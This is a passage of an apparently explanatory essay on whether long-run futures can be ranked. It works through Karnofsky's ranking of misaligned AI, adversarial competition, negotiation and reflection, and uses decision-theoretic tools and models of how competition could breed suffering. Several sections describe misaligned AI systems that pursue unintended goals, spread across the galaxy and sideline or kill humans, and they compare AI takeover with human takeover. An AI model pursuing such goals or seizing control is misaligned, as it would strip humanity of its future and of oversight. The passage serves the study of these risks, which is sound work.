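# Whether possible long-run futures can be ranked completely and absolutely from worst to best

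## The ranking of four futures and the two questions it raises

A long-run future is a way things could go for humanity, and whatever comes after it, over thousands or millions of years. Moral philosophers compare such futures as part of the study of value. People who work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) compare them because they think the events of a few decades may settle which future comes about. Some comparisons look easy, since almost everyone would put a free and flourishing civilisation above extinction. Comparing a tyranny that spans the galaxy with a galaxy that holds no people is much harder, and such pairs may not all have an answer.

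In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) ranks four possibilities from worst to best. Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had argued in earlier essays that AI could soon automate scientific research, and that the resulting burst of technology could lead to a stable civilisation across the galaxy. The four possibilities are "types of transition" into that era, and each could lead to many outcomes. The list therefore ranks kinds of future. A kind of future is a class of particular futures that share some feature, and a particular future is one fully specified way the long run could go.

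### The four places

Karnofsky ranks misaligned AI last because it could sideline humans and everything they value. In this future, AI systems that pursue objectives their makers did not intend control what happens. For example, a company might hand its research over to AI systems that training has left with some odd goal. Those systems could then spread from star to star and build whatever serves that goal, while humans live on at the margins or die because they are in the way.

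The next place in the ranking depends on digital people, a technology Karnofsky describes in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. Digital people are minds like human minds that run on computers. Anyone with the right access could copy them as easily as any other software, run them perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than a human brain, and house them wherever a computer can operate. Karnofsky assumes they are conscious and should have human rights.

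Suppose several rival countries or coalitions have digital people, or well-behaved AI systems that can copy themselves without limit. Whoever multiplies and expands fastest gains the most influence, so they all hurry, and some may attack before a rival gets too far ahead. Karnofsky calls this "Adversarial Technological Maturity"; a plainer name is adversarial competition. It could end with a ruler who repeals the rights of the digital people in some region and reprograms their virtual world to reset to an earlier state whenever the ruler is about to lose power. Nobody in that world would have to age or die. Karnofsky suggests that by the time anyone objects, the computers might be light-years from any outsider who would want to interfere.

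Karnofsky ranks adversarial competition low because of such endings, and because he worries that hasty, careless groups could outnumber everyone else and decide what much of the galaxy is like. He does not argue separately for ranking it above misaligned AI. A natural reason is that the winners would be people, or AI systems that serve people, so some of what humans care about would probably survive. He does cite an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman that such competition is unlikely to eliminate nice things altogether.

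Negotiation and governance ranks second from the top. In this future, countries foresee the scramble and agree on terms in advance. Each country, or each person, might get the right to create a certain number of digital people, under human rights protections and within a certain region of space. This prevents the race and the war but does not guarantee a good settlement. Karnofsky notes that some possible terms are far more just than others.

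The top-ranked future is reflection, in which the world coordinates well enough to put off every irreversible step, and people then work out together what they want the future to be. Karnofsky takes the model from the philosopher Toby Ord, who calls such a period the Long Reflection. Ord places it after humanity has drastically reduced existential risk (the risk of extinction or of some other permanent ruin) and before humanity fulfils its potential. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects proposals for its length, which range from centuries to millions of years. Digital people might help, since someone could make fast-running copies of themselves to study one question in philosophy and report their conclusions. Reflection ranks first because it keeps options open and might end in a fair compromise between different outlooks, but Karnofsky is unsure whether there is "really any hope" of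 a reasonably good and fair result.

The top two places may also be harder to tell apart than the list suggests. Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson, whose criticisms the EA Forum page summarises, object that humanity could hardly remove nearly all existential risk without first making large, irreversible decisions about space settlement and global governance, which the long reflection was supposed to postpone. If they are right, a world would need much of a negotiated settlement before it could start reflecting. William MacAskill, who promoted the long reflection alongside Ord, has since widened the idea. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) treats it as one of several proposals for a "viatopia", a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what it would look like.

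### The footnote

Karnofsky's footnote to the second-worst place in the ranking begins, "The order of goodness isn't absolute, of course." In an absolute ranking, every case of a higher kind of future would be better than every case of a lower kind. Karnofsky thinks some versions of adversarial competition could be worse than misaligned AI, for example if power goes to those who deliberately inflict suffering, whether out of cruelty, as punishment or to carry out a threat. A galaxy whose rulers keep vast numbers of digital people in torment seems worse than a galaxy wasted on machines that pursue a pointless target, with nobody in it to hurt.

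Four years later, people still disagreed about the order of the bottom places, and not only about occasional exceptions. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson leans towards the view that a seizure of power by AI would be less bad in expectation than one by a human, partly because humans are likelier to be sadistic or vengeful. Human takeover is only one of the ways adversarial competition might end, so this view does not by itself reverse Karnofsky's order. Karnofsky, by then at the AI company Anthropic, still worried about both dangers. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he asked whether AI would take over the world, and whether it would be too loyal to its owners and "put psychopaths in charge of the universe".

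### Two frames for acting on the ranking

Karnofsky introduced the ranking to explain one of two outlooks on what to do about AI. Under the caution frame, the main danger is that people develop advanced AI too fast or too recklessly, so that everyone loses. Under the competition frame, what matters most is who develops it first. Karnofsky's later *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* sums up the caution frame as "will we screw things up and all lose?" and the competition frame as "will the right or the wrong people build powerful AI first?" People who hold one frame often favour policies that look harmful to people who hold the other. Karnofsky gives both serious weight but fears that the competition frame will be overrated, since it is easier to get excited about good guys beating bad guys than about avoiding a disaster nobody intends.

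Adversarial competition, a state of the world after the advanced technology exists, is easily confused with the competition frame, which is a strategy for the time before. Following the strategy doesn't have to lead to that state. Karnofsky imagines a government that adopts the competition frame, gets to advanced AI long before anyone else, and then decides so well that adversarial competition never starts. But failure in the earlier race could make the later struggle more likely.

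### What a ranking needs

Any ranking of futures relies on a relation called betterness, which holds when one future is at least as good as another, morally and all things considered. Write $x \succeq y$ for "$x$ is at least as good as $y$". $x$ is better than $y$ when $x \succeq y$ holds and $y \succeq x$ does not, and the two are equally good when both hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out two conditions for a person's preferences that can be applied directly to betterness.

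Transitivity requires that if $x \succeq y$ and $y \succeq z$, then $x \succeq z$. If a negotiated settlement is at least as good as a scramble for the galaxy, and the scramble is at least as good as a takeover by misaligned AI, then the settlement must be at least as good as the takeover. The money pump is a practical argument for transitive preferences. Someone who likes B at least as much as A, likes C at least as much as B, and yet prefers A to C will trade A for B, trade B for C, and then pay to get A back, ending up with A again but less money. The philosopher John Broome defends the transitivity of betterness more directly, claiming that it is part of what "better" means. Larry Temkin disagrees, arguing that the factors that matter can change from one comparison to the next, as when speed matters most in comparing one pair of cars and safety in comparing another.

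Completeness, which is more doubtful, requires that for any $x$ and $y$, either $x \succeq y$ or $y \succeq x$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. When completeness fails for a pair, the two items are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz's example is a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and they don't seem equally good either. (The encyclopedia's *Incommensurable Values* calls all such pairs incommensurable, and keeps "incomparable" for those between which no positive relation of any sort holds.)

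Nobody gets to pick a future outright, so a ranking also has to bear on choices under risk. A lottery, in the technical sense, is a set of possible futures with a probability for each. Its expected value is the sum of the values of those futures, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EV = p_1 v_1 + p_2 v_2 + \dots + p_n v_n$$

The encyclopedia illustrates this with holidays. Suppose you rank Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and would be just as happy with Bangkok for certain as with a lottery that gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is worth 0 and Cardiff is worth 1, the lottery is worth 3/4, and so is Bangkok.

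The sum depends on how far apart the futures are in value as well as on their order, and Karnofsky's list gives little more than the order. For example, someone might have to choose between adversarial competition for certain and an even chance of misaligned AI or a negotiated settlement. If misaligned AI has a value of 0 and the settlement has a value of 3, the gamble is worth 1.5. The gamble is then better if adversarial competition is worth 1 and worse if it is worth 2, and both values are consistent with the ranking. Karnofsky does say that the bottom two kinds seem "a lot worse" than the others, which fits a value of 1 more easily than a value of 2.

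### Exceptions and gaps

This ranking raises two questions. The first is whether the order of the kinds of future holds in every case or has exceptions. The second is whether, for any two particular futures, one is always better or they are equally good, or whether some pairs are incomparable.

A ranking of kinds of futures can have exceptions even when every pair of particular futures can be compared. Suppose there were only four possible futures: two of adversarial competition, worth 6 and 1, and two of misaligned AI, worth 3 and 2. Any two of them can be compared by value, so the ranking of the four is complete. Adversarial competition is better on average (3.5 against 2.5), but its worse case is worse than both misaligned AI cases, so the ranking of the kinds is not absolute.

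A ranking can also have gaps without having exceptions. Suppose a long reflection could lead to either of two futures, one devoted to science and exploration and the other to a contemplative religious life. Suppose these two are incomparable, but each is better than every misaligned AI future. Then reflection ranks above misaligned AI without exception, but the ranking of particular futures is incomplete.

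The two problems overlap in one case, when two incomparable futures belong to different kinds. The future of the higher kind is then not better than the one of the lower kind, so the ranking of kinds is not absolute, even though neither future is worse than the other. Karnofsky's footnote describes a different case, in which a future of the higher kind is *worse* than one of the lower kind. Calling one future worse than another presupposes that the two are comparable, so the footnote answers only the question about exceptions and leaves open whether some other pair of futures might be incomparable.

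### The call for research

Some months after the ranking, Karnofsky (2022), in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, asked other people to work on the values behind it, specifically how we should value utopia, dystopia, a world run by misaligned AI and "more middling outcomes" relative to each other. These are outcomes, whereas the 2021 list ranked routes. The new list defines dystopia as an outcome nearly as bad as possible, so misaligned AI no longer automatically ranks last, and part of the research is to find out how far above dystopia it belongs.

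Karnofsky complained that most existing answers come from people who are "all-in" on one ethical system, according to which roughly all that matters is the odds of utopia, or else the odds of dystopia. Suppose a policy would raise the chance of utopia from 20% to 22% and the chance of dystopia from 1% to 6%. Someone who counts only utopia approves of it, and someone who counts only dystopia is appalled. Both can rank policies easily, but all they can tell each other is that they have different goals. Karnofsky thought that researchers could do better, perhaps by finding valuations that people with different values would all gain from acting on. He also thought the practical stakes were high. People deciding whether to press for caution or to help particular developers get ahead could find it as useful to know how bad a misaligned AI future would be, compared with the alternatives, as to know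 how likely it is.

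## How to rank kinds of future that each contain better and worse cases

Even a complete ranking of particular futures from worst to best would not settle whether adversarial competition is better than misaligned AI, because each of those kinds covers many futures at different places in the ranking. Logicians face the same difficulty when they extend an order of single possible worlds to sets of worlds, and they call it the lifting problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes several solutions, which can give different results for the same two sets.

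### Three standards

An absolute ranking has to meet the strictest standard, which is that every case of the higher kind is better than every case of the lower kind. If even one competition future is no better than one misaligned AI future, competition does not rank above misaligned AI by this standard.

The encyclopedia also describes looser rules. One requires only that for each future of the lower kind, some future of the higher kind is at least as good, so in effect it compares the best cases. Another compares the two kinds' best cases and also their worst cases. Neither rule uses probabilities, so a one-in-a-million case can count for as much as the typical one.

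To bring in probabilities, treat each kind as a lottery over the particular futures it contains. The middle standard is then stochastic dominance, which Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, defines as follows. Kind $A$ dominates kind $B$ if, for every level of value $v$,

$$P(A \text{ is worth at least } v) \ge P(B \text{ is worth at least } v)$$

and for some level the first probability is strictly greater. For example, let competition have an even chance of being worth 6 or 2, and misaligned AI an even chance of being worth 4 or 1.

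| Level of value | Chance that competition reaches it | Chance that misaligned AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 50% | 0% |

Competition dominates here. But its worse case, at 2, is worse than misaligned AI's better case, at 4, so the ranking is not absolute.

Tarsney illustrates dominance with two tickets for a coin toss. One pays $1 on heads and the other pays $2 on tails. The $2 ticket dominates because it pays more and is just as likely to win, but anyone who picks it will wish they hadn't if the coin lands heads. Someone who picks the dominant kind of future could be unlucky in the same way. Almost all decision theorists still accept that it is irrational to choose a dominated option. For any level of value, the dominant option gives you at least as good a chance of reaching it.

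The weakest of the three standards is higher expected value. Dominance guarantees it, provided the expected values are finite. To see why, list the possible levels of value in ascending order, $v_0 < v_1 < \dots < v_n$. The expected value of a lottery $V$ is then

$$EV = v_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{n} (v_k - v_{k-1})\,P(V \ge v_k)$$

For each kind of future, every step up the scale adds to the total the step's height times the chance of reaching at least that level. If one kind is at least as likely as another to reach every level, and more likely to reach one of them, its total must be larger. In the table, the total is 4 for competition and 2.5 for misaligned AI.

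One kind of future can be better on average than another without dominating it. In the earlier example of four futures, if the better and worse cases of each kind are equally likely, competition (worth 6 or 1) is better on average than misaligned AI (worth 3 or 2). But misaligned AI is certain to be worth at least 2, while competition has only a 50% chance of being worth that much, so competition does not dominate.

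In a footnote to *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky drops the requirement that every case of a higher-ranked kind of future be better than every case of a lower-ranked one. He doesn't say what weaker standard he uses instead, but he calls the bottom two kinds "a lot worse", which sounds like a judgement about averages.

### How a one per cent risk can reverse the order

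Let misaligned AI be worth $m$ on average. Let competition be worth $a$, except that with probability $q$ the victors are cruel and it is worth $-d$. The expected value of competition is

$$(1-q)a - qd = a - q(a+d)$$

This falls below $m$, and the order of the two kinds reverses, when

$$q > \frac{a-m}{a+d}$$

With $a = 10$, $m = 0$ and $d = 1000$, the threshold is 10/1010, or about 1%. At exactly 1%, competition is better than misaligned AI in 99 cases out of 100 but slightly worse on average, at −0.1.

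Misaligned AI may have terrible cases of its own. If it has a 1% chance of −1,000 and a value of 0 otherwise, then $m = -10$ and the threshold rises to 20/1010, or about 2%. It also becomes possible for competition to dominate. When $q$ is no more than 1%, competition is at least as likely as misaligned AI to avoid the −1,000 case and has a higher value when it does, so it dominates. When $q$ is between 1% and about 2%, competition has the higher expected value but doesn't dominate, and above about 2% it has the lower expected value. The ranking therefore depends on how much likelier the cruel cases are under one kind than under the other, as well as how bad they are.

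When $m = 0$, the threshold depends only on the ratio of $d$ to $a$. If the cruel case is as bad as the ordinary case is good, the order reverses at 50%. If it is ten times as bad, the order reverses at about 9%, and if it is a thousand times as bad, at about 0.1%. Reasonable moral views differ on this ratio by far more than a factor of ten. To illustrate this, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), assign 1 to the best feasible future, 0 to extinction and either −1 or −10,000 to the worst feasible future, depending on the view. If a kind of future will turn out to be either the best feasible or the worst, it is better than extinction on the first view as long as the chance of the worst is below 50%, but on the second view only if that chance is below about 0.01%.

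So which kind of future is better on average can depend on very unlikely cases. Someone who can't tell whether the chance of cruel victors is 0.5% or 3% can't say which kind is better on average in either version of the example, even if they are confident about the usual outcome.

### What the numbers assume

Adding 500 to every value, or doubling them all, leaves $(a-m)/(a+d)$ unchanged, so the thresholds do not depend on where zero is or how large a unit is. But they do depend on the relative distances between values. If the cruel case is worth −100 instead of −1,000, the 1% threshold becomes 9%. Comparing expected values therefore requires an interval scale, on which relative distances are meaningful, whereas dominance requires only the order of the futures and their probabilities.

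Tarsney distinguishes two accounts of where the distances come from. On one account, ethics determines them without reference to risk, perhaps by counting lives, and a further principle requires maximising the expected total. The traditional argument for that principle is that following it almost certainly gives the best result over a long enough series of independent gambles. Most philosophers who have examined the argument reject it, partly because nobody faces an infinite series. The argument looks especially weak here because humanity gets only one long-run future.

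On the other account, the numbers summarise how someone ranks gambles. Forethought takes this approach. It counts a near-best future as more than twice as good as some other future if a coin flip between the near-best future and extinction is better than getting the other future for certain. In the first version of the example, a value of −1,000 means that getting misaligned AI for certain is exactly as good as competition with a 10-in-1,010 chance of cruel victors. The threshold is then a premise, because someone first judges how much risk of cruelty would be too much and then sets $d$ to match.

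On this account, two people could agree about everything that would happen in a cruel galaxy and still choose different values of $d$, because the usual axioms permit any degree of caution. Tarsney points out that the axioms don't even require someone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten. The account also assumes a complete ranking of lotteries, which some moral views don't provide.

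Tarsney would rather use dominance as the only test, so that an option is permissible unless another option dominates it. This test doesn't rank the two kinds in the first version of the example, since neither dominates. It can rank more options once we include people's uncertainty about how much value the universe contains regardless of what humans do, for instance on distant planets. If the total is what matters, that background value is added to both kinds, which makes their possible totals more alike. Tarsney proves that when the background uncertainty is wide enough, and extreme totals are likely enough, an option with a higher expected value dominates.

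In the example, suppose $q$ is 0.5% and misaligned AI is certain to be worth 0. If we add a background value that follows a double-exponential distribution with a scale of 1,000 (a sharp peak with a tail on each side that shrinks exponentially), competition becomes more likely than misaligned AI to reach every level of total value. Dominance requires far more background uncertainty when an option's advantage depends on a tiny chance of an astronomical payoff. Tarsney regards this as a merit because it lets people turn down such gambles.

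### Overlap at the top

Karnofsky's footnote gives an example only from the bottom of the ranking, but negotiation and reflection overlap too. A treaty might give distant stars to whoever arrives first, and a tiny number of people could end up owning most of them. It might instead give everyone an equal share, and many shares would go to people who waste them or use them to do harm. Forethought warns that such mistakes could last, since the first settlers would take nearly all the resources that humanity will ever reach. A treaty might also let people own digital minds as they own software today.

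Reflection can also end badly. The first generation able to lock in its values might do so before thinking much about them. Values might drift until people pursue worthless things. Or a society might fear moral error so much that it meddles in everything and stifles the openness it needs to make progress.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think failures like these are easy because a near-best future is a narrow target. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a "mostly-great" future as one worth at least half as much. In a simple model, a future's value is the product of several independent factors, such as how well digital minds fare or how diverse lives are. Each factor's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score on each is 0.5, but the average value of a future is only about 0.03, and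 three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.035.

This model makes overlap between the top two kinds hard to avoid. Suppose a long reflection scores 0.9 on four factors but only 0.05 on the fifth, because it gets the treatment of digital minds badly wrong. Its value is about 0.03. A mediocre treaty that scores 0.6 on all five has a value of about 0.08, more than twice as much.

How narrow the target is depends on the moral view. If value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect society that fills only the Milky Way achieves about one 20-billionth of the feasible value, since about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Many views that put a ceiling on value are no more forgiving. Some add up goods and bads separately, with a ceiling on the goods and an equal floor under the bads. If one happy society around one star is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, then one comparably terrible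 star system among $10^{22}$ would stop a civilisation from being mostly great.

The views that remain forgiving subtract bads from goods and then apply a low ceiling to the result. Forethought finds these views implausible because they imply that a slight shift in a vast civilisation's balance of goods and bads could lift it from no better than extinction to near-best. On such a view, though, the better treaties and the better reflections would all be close to the ceiling in value, so it would matter much less which of them came about.

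People might hit even a narrow target if they used the time for reflection to discover what is good and then pursued it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse give two reasons for this hope: AI advisers could reason about ethics better than any human, and people with enormous wealth might run out of selfish uses for it and spend the rest on others. But today's agreement about health and wealth doesn't show that people share ultimate values, since health and wealth help with almost any goal. People who want similar things now could want very different things later, just as two people who walk from the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

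MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that widespread convergence is unlikely whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do exist, they may be so alien to what people want that few would act on them. If they don't, the case for convergence is weaker still. Even two people who both wanted to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently, and nothing would lead them to the same answers.

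They are more hopeful about compromise. For example, most people might want a pleasant society in the Milky Way, while a minority wants to fill the universe with as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes this galaxy and the minority takes the rest, each gets almost everything it wants. A negotiated settlement like this could be better than a reflection that ends in a mistaken consensus.

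Bargaining also has dangers. So few people might hold power that nobody with good values takes part, or a majority might ban whatever a minority prizes most. Some groups might threaten to create things that others abhor. On views that give bads extra weight, carrying out even a few such threats could wipe out most of the value of the future, and Forethought accepts that the result could be worse than extinction. Such a future could also be worse than a misaligned AI future with nobody in it to suffer, even though Karnofsky ranks negotiated futures second-best and misaligned AI futures worst.

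MacAskill estimates the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5–10% of the best feasible, so futures in which humanity survives could still vary greatly in value. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives an example with an 80% chance of avoiding extinction, AI takeover and other near-total losses of value, and an average value of 10% if humanity does avoid them. Removing the remaining 20% risk would add 2% of the best feasible value, while making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would add 72%. The series mostly leaves aside futures worse than extinction, so the full spread is wider than these figures suggest.

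Futures with reflection could still be the best kind on average, even though they don't always turn out better than other kinds. A world that has time to notice its mistakes seems more likely to reach a narrow range of good outcomes than one that has already committed the resources of other star systems.

### Splitting the kinds

Dividing the kinds more finely can remove some exceptions but leave others. In the first version of the example, splitting competition by whether the victors are cruel gives three kinds with an absolute order, from best to worst: competition without cruel victors (10), misaligned AI (0), and competition with cruel victors (−1,000). But if misaligned AI also has a −1,000 case, it has to be split too. Victors who are not cruel may still work digital people to exhaustion because they never think about them. Five yes-or-no distinctions produce 32 kinds and ten produce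 1,024, and futures within each kind can still differ in ways that nobody listed.

Sorting futures directly by value would make the ranking true only by definition, as "competition that turns out well" always beats "competition that turns out badly". A label like "cruel victors" is more useful because people can look for cruelty in a leader or a movement before they know how good or bad the resulting future would be.

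Another option is to compare only futures that match in other respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to the logician Georg Henrik von Wright, who held that preferring one state to another means preferring it whether or not any third thing is true, as long as that third thing is the same on both sides. Suppose the third thing is mass torment, and competition is worth 10 without torment and −990 with it, while misaligned AI is worth 0 without torment and −1,000 with it. Competition is better by 10 in both matched comparisons. But if torment has a 3% chance under competition and a 1% chance under misaligned AI, competition is worth −20 on average and misaligned AI is worth −10. One kind of future can therefore be better in every matched comparison and still be the worse choice for someone choosing between the kinds.

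Dividing the kinds of future more finely does not remove this limitation. A government deciding whether to join a race cannot choose the version without cruel victors. Joining could lead to any of the versions, so to judge that decision the government still needs to know how likely cruelty is and how much would be lost if it happened.

If the kinds are split far enough, each contains a single future. Two kinds can then no longer overlap, and ranking kinds is the same as ranking particular futures, some pairs of which may be incomparable. But kinds this narrow are useless for planning. A diplomat may be able to tell that two countries have started to race, and perhaps that one of their leaders enjoys cruelty, but cannot tell which exact history of the next million years will follow.

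## How competition could favour suffering

Adversarial competition could lead to great suffering by favouring groups that expand fast, whatever life is like for their members. It could also help cruel people win power, or make threats of torment a useful weapon.

The footnote in *How to make the best of the most important century?* is about deliberate suffering, which someone inflicts for its own sake, rather than incidental suffering, which is a side effect of something else. A shipyard might work a million digital people to exhaustion because that is the cheapest way to build spacecraft. If unconscious software could do the job for less, the owners would switch to it and the suffering would stop. But if prison keepers torment a million digital people for having fought on the losing side, they have no use for unconscious inmates, and might redesign the inmates to suffer more. Deliberate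 suffering could therefore be more intense than incidental suffering and last longer.

### Selection for growth

Karnofsky points readers to *The Future of Human Evolution*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for the long-run version of the worry that careless groups will outnumber everyone else. Bostrom argues that once minds can copy and redesign themselves, evolution could keep producing more intelligent forms of organisation while slowly removing everyone we would care about. People might hand over one mental task after another to unconscious software that does it better, until nobody conscious is left. Or minds might stay conscious but give up art, play and friendship because these get in the way of work.

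A small difference in growth is enough. Suppose two groups start out equal in number. One puts everything into growth and grows by 10% a year. The other spends a little on making its members' lives good and grows by 9%. After $t$ years, the faster group outnumbers the slower one by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1.10}{1.09}\right)^t$$

The factor is about 96 after 500 years and more than 9,000 after 1,000 years. This can happen even if nobody in the faster group dislikes happiness.

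In *The Universal Plot*, Gómez-Emilsson (2017) warns of a takeover by "pure replicators", but thinks it can still be prevented. A pure replicator is a mind that doesn't care how it or anyone else feels. It puts all its resources into surviving and copying itself, even if that means constant suffering. This gives it an advantage over minds that use some of their resources to make the world better.

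Such indifference does not specifically favour pain. If contented minds work better, selection will favour contentment, and if unconscious software uses fewer resources, there may be nobody left to suffer. Suffering spreads only where something like pain is an efficient way to get work done. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* describes how an advanced AI might run vast numbers of subroutines (small programs inside a larger one) that resemble the pain programs in human brains closely enough to suffer, while its operators might care more about profit and power than about that suffering. The essay gives a probability of about 70% that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents. That estimate leaves out happiness, so the future could still be good on balance.

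Carl Shulman, whom Karnofsky also cites, replies to this kind of pessimism by imagining two civilisations that start colonising an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would expand almost exactly as fast, because they could behave like Locusts until their probes reached the most distant galaxies within range and only then start to devote resources to happy lives.

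Waiting costs very little. A self-copying probe has to carry a huge store of software, star maps and technical knowledge anyway, and an instruction to build happy societies later might enlarge that store by one part in a billion. Most of a probe's mass is engines, fuel and machinery, so the instruction might slow it by only one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be behind by

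$$10^{10} \times 10^{-12} = 0.01 \text{ light-years}$$

Meteorites and uneven distances between stars would make a bigger difference than that. In an endless universe, the Locusts' lead would keep growing until they had surrounded their rivals and taken nearly everything. But the universe's expansion is carrying most galaxies out of reach, so the competition has to end. Error-correcting codes could protect the instruction along the way, making harmful mutations far rarer than in living things.

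The growth example has a different outcome because the slower group spends resources on its members' comfort every year, and the lost growth compounds. Shulman's Eudaimonians spend theirs on happy lives after the race, when falling behind no longer matters. This takes great patience, though patience is easier to program into a probe than to find in a human ruler. They must also have enough left for happy lives after defending the star systems they have taken. The plan does little for any minds that work during the race, although probes that consist mostly of engines and fuel may not have room for many.

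Bostrom's own remedy is a singleton, his term for a single authority at the highest level that can stop internal rivals from overturning it. It could be a world government, an AI or even a moral code that everyone follows. A singleton could change what evolution favours, for instance by taxing groups that neglect their members.

Selection gives weak support to the exception in Karnofsky's footnote. It could produce a miserable galaxy, but nobody there would have to want misery. Misaligned AI systems that competed with one another would be under the same pressure, so selection is not a clear reason to rank competition below misaligned AI.

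### Cruel victors

A contest could also end with rulers who want others to suffer. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) considers people with high levels of Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's importance), psychopathy (callousness without guilt) or sadism (pleasure in others' pain). Its main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing victims. Hitler ordered a film of the hanging of the men who tried to kill him in 1944 and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched it over and over.

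People with these traits often crave power and may be more willing than others to lie, betray allies and take risks to get it. A scramble for the galaxy would be turbulent and competitive, and *What is malevolence?*, a later review of the evidence, cites research suggesting that narcissism helps politicians in turbulent times and that milder forms of psychopathy help in highly competitive settings.

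Technology could also remove limits that tyrants have faced. Althaus and Baumann ask readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with obedient advanced AI and the ability to upload their minds to computers. Such a ruler would never have to die, and might eventually control the observable universe with nobody left to restrain them.

The historical evidence on malevolent leaders is hard to interpret because historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm, and because extremist ideology or political instability may explain the harm better than personality does. Althaus and Baumann reply that some people who rose to power in autocratic systems, such as Lee Kuan Yew and Mikhail Gorbachev, used it fairly well, so the individual can make a difference. But they call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad risks such as war and arms races "fairly weak".

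Surveys suggest that the traits themselves are not rare. *What is malevolence?* collects these figures:

| Trait or attitude | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 11,497 adults in 16 samples, from various Western countries | 4.5% |
| Narcissistic personality disorder | 43,093 US adults | 6.2% |
| Would like to make some people suffer, even at the price of going to hell with them | More than 37,000 people from over 30 countries | 16.7% |
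| Would take a punch so that someone they dislike gets two | The same 37,000 people | 21.1% |
| Take revenge for a serious wrong | The Socio-Economic Panel, a German survey, in 2021 | About 12% |

The figures for the two disorders depend heavily on how researchers define them. The estimate for psychopathy has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 7.9%, and it drops to 1.2% with a standard checklist that critics say relies too much on criminal behaviour. The estimate for narcissistic personality disorder drops from 6.2% to 1.0% if every symptom that counts towards the diagnosis has to cause distress or impairment. The answers about attitudes are also hard to interpret, because some respondents were probably joking, others may have hidden views they were ashamed of, and agreeing with a sentence about hell is very different from creating a hell.

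It is less clear whether such people are more likely than others to reach top positions. Psychopathy was more common, at 12.9%, in samples of managers, executives and certain other professionals. Candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than students on a five-point scale of the general tendency to pursue one's own interests at others' expense. But psychopathy, especially its impulsive side, is also associated with prison and homelessness, and narcissists can lose support once people get to know them.

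A simple formula shows how much a competitive advantage would matter. Let $p$ be the share of contenders who are cruel, and suppose each of them is $r$ times as likely to win as any other contender. The chance that the winner is cruel is then

$$\frac{rp}{rp + (1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 3%, roughly the share of people on a public survey website whose answers are, on average, at least as dark as agreeing with every dark statement. If cruel contenders have no advantage, the chance of a cruel winner is also 3%. It rises to about 8% if they are three times as likely to win as others, and to about 24% if they are ten times as likely. Most people with such scores would presumably not torment a galaxy if they controlled one. If one in five would, the 8% falls to a little under 2%, which is still above the 1% threshold in the first version of the earlier example.

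These numbers don't measure how much suffering the winner would want. Experiments suggest that sadists care whether their victims are really suffering, but *What is malevolence?* leaves open whether a powerful sadist would want suffering that they could never observe. A sadist who wanted only suffering they could observe might want little compared with what a galaxy could contain, because one person can watch only so many victims, even with many copies of themselves.

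Someone who believes in punishment has no such limit, because the amount of suffering they want depends on how many people they think deserve it. Althaus has argued that fanatics may be more worrying than sadists for this reason. Fanatics may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers and count everyone who rejects their ideology as a wrongdoer, which would include most of humanity. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in which 11–14% of respondents in the US, the UK and Pakistan agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people. Respondents may have been thinking of a few murderers, but in a future with digital people, someone could build a hell and keep it running for as long as the computers lasted.

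Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests for malevolence that people can't cheat, so that institutions could screen candidates for powerful positions. Current tests mostly use interviews or questionnaires, and an intelligent, self-controlled person can lie in both. Asking former colleagues may work better. Other proposals, such as spreading power more widely and protecting whistleblowers, don't require anyone to identify the dangerous person in advance. Any of these measures would be hard to introduce during a race, when rivals are in a hurry and a ruthless leader may look like an asset.

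This is the most direct support for Karnofsky's exception. Ruthlessness helps competitors win, and cruelty may be favoured only because it tends to accompany ruthlessness. But after winning, a cruel victor can pursue suffering as a goal, with far more resources than any past tyrant had.

### Threats

Even people who take no pleasure in suffering might use it as leverage. Suppose a group that cares about digital people controls some star systems, and a rival wants part of them. The rival threatens to create millions of digital people and torment them unless the group hands over what it wants. Here are some possible payoffs, measured against a world with no threat:

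| What happens | Threatener | Target | Does anyone suffer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | No |
| The target gives in | +10 | −10 | No |
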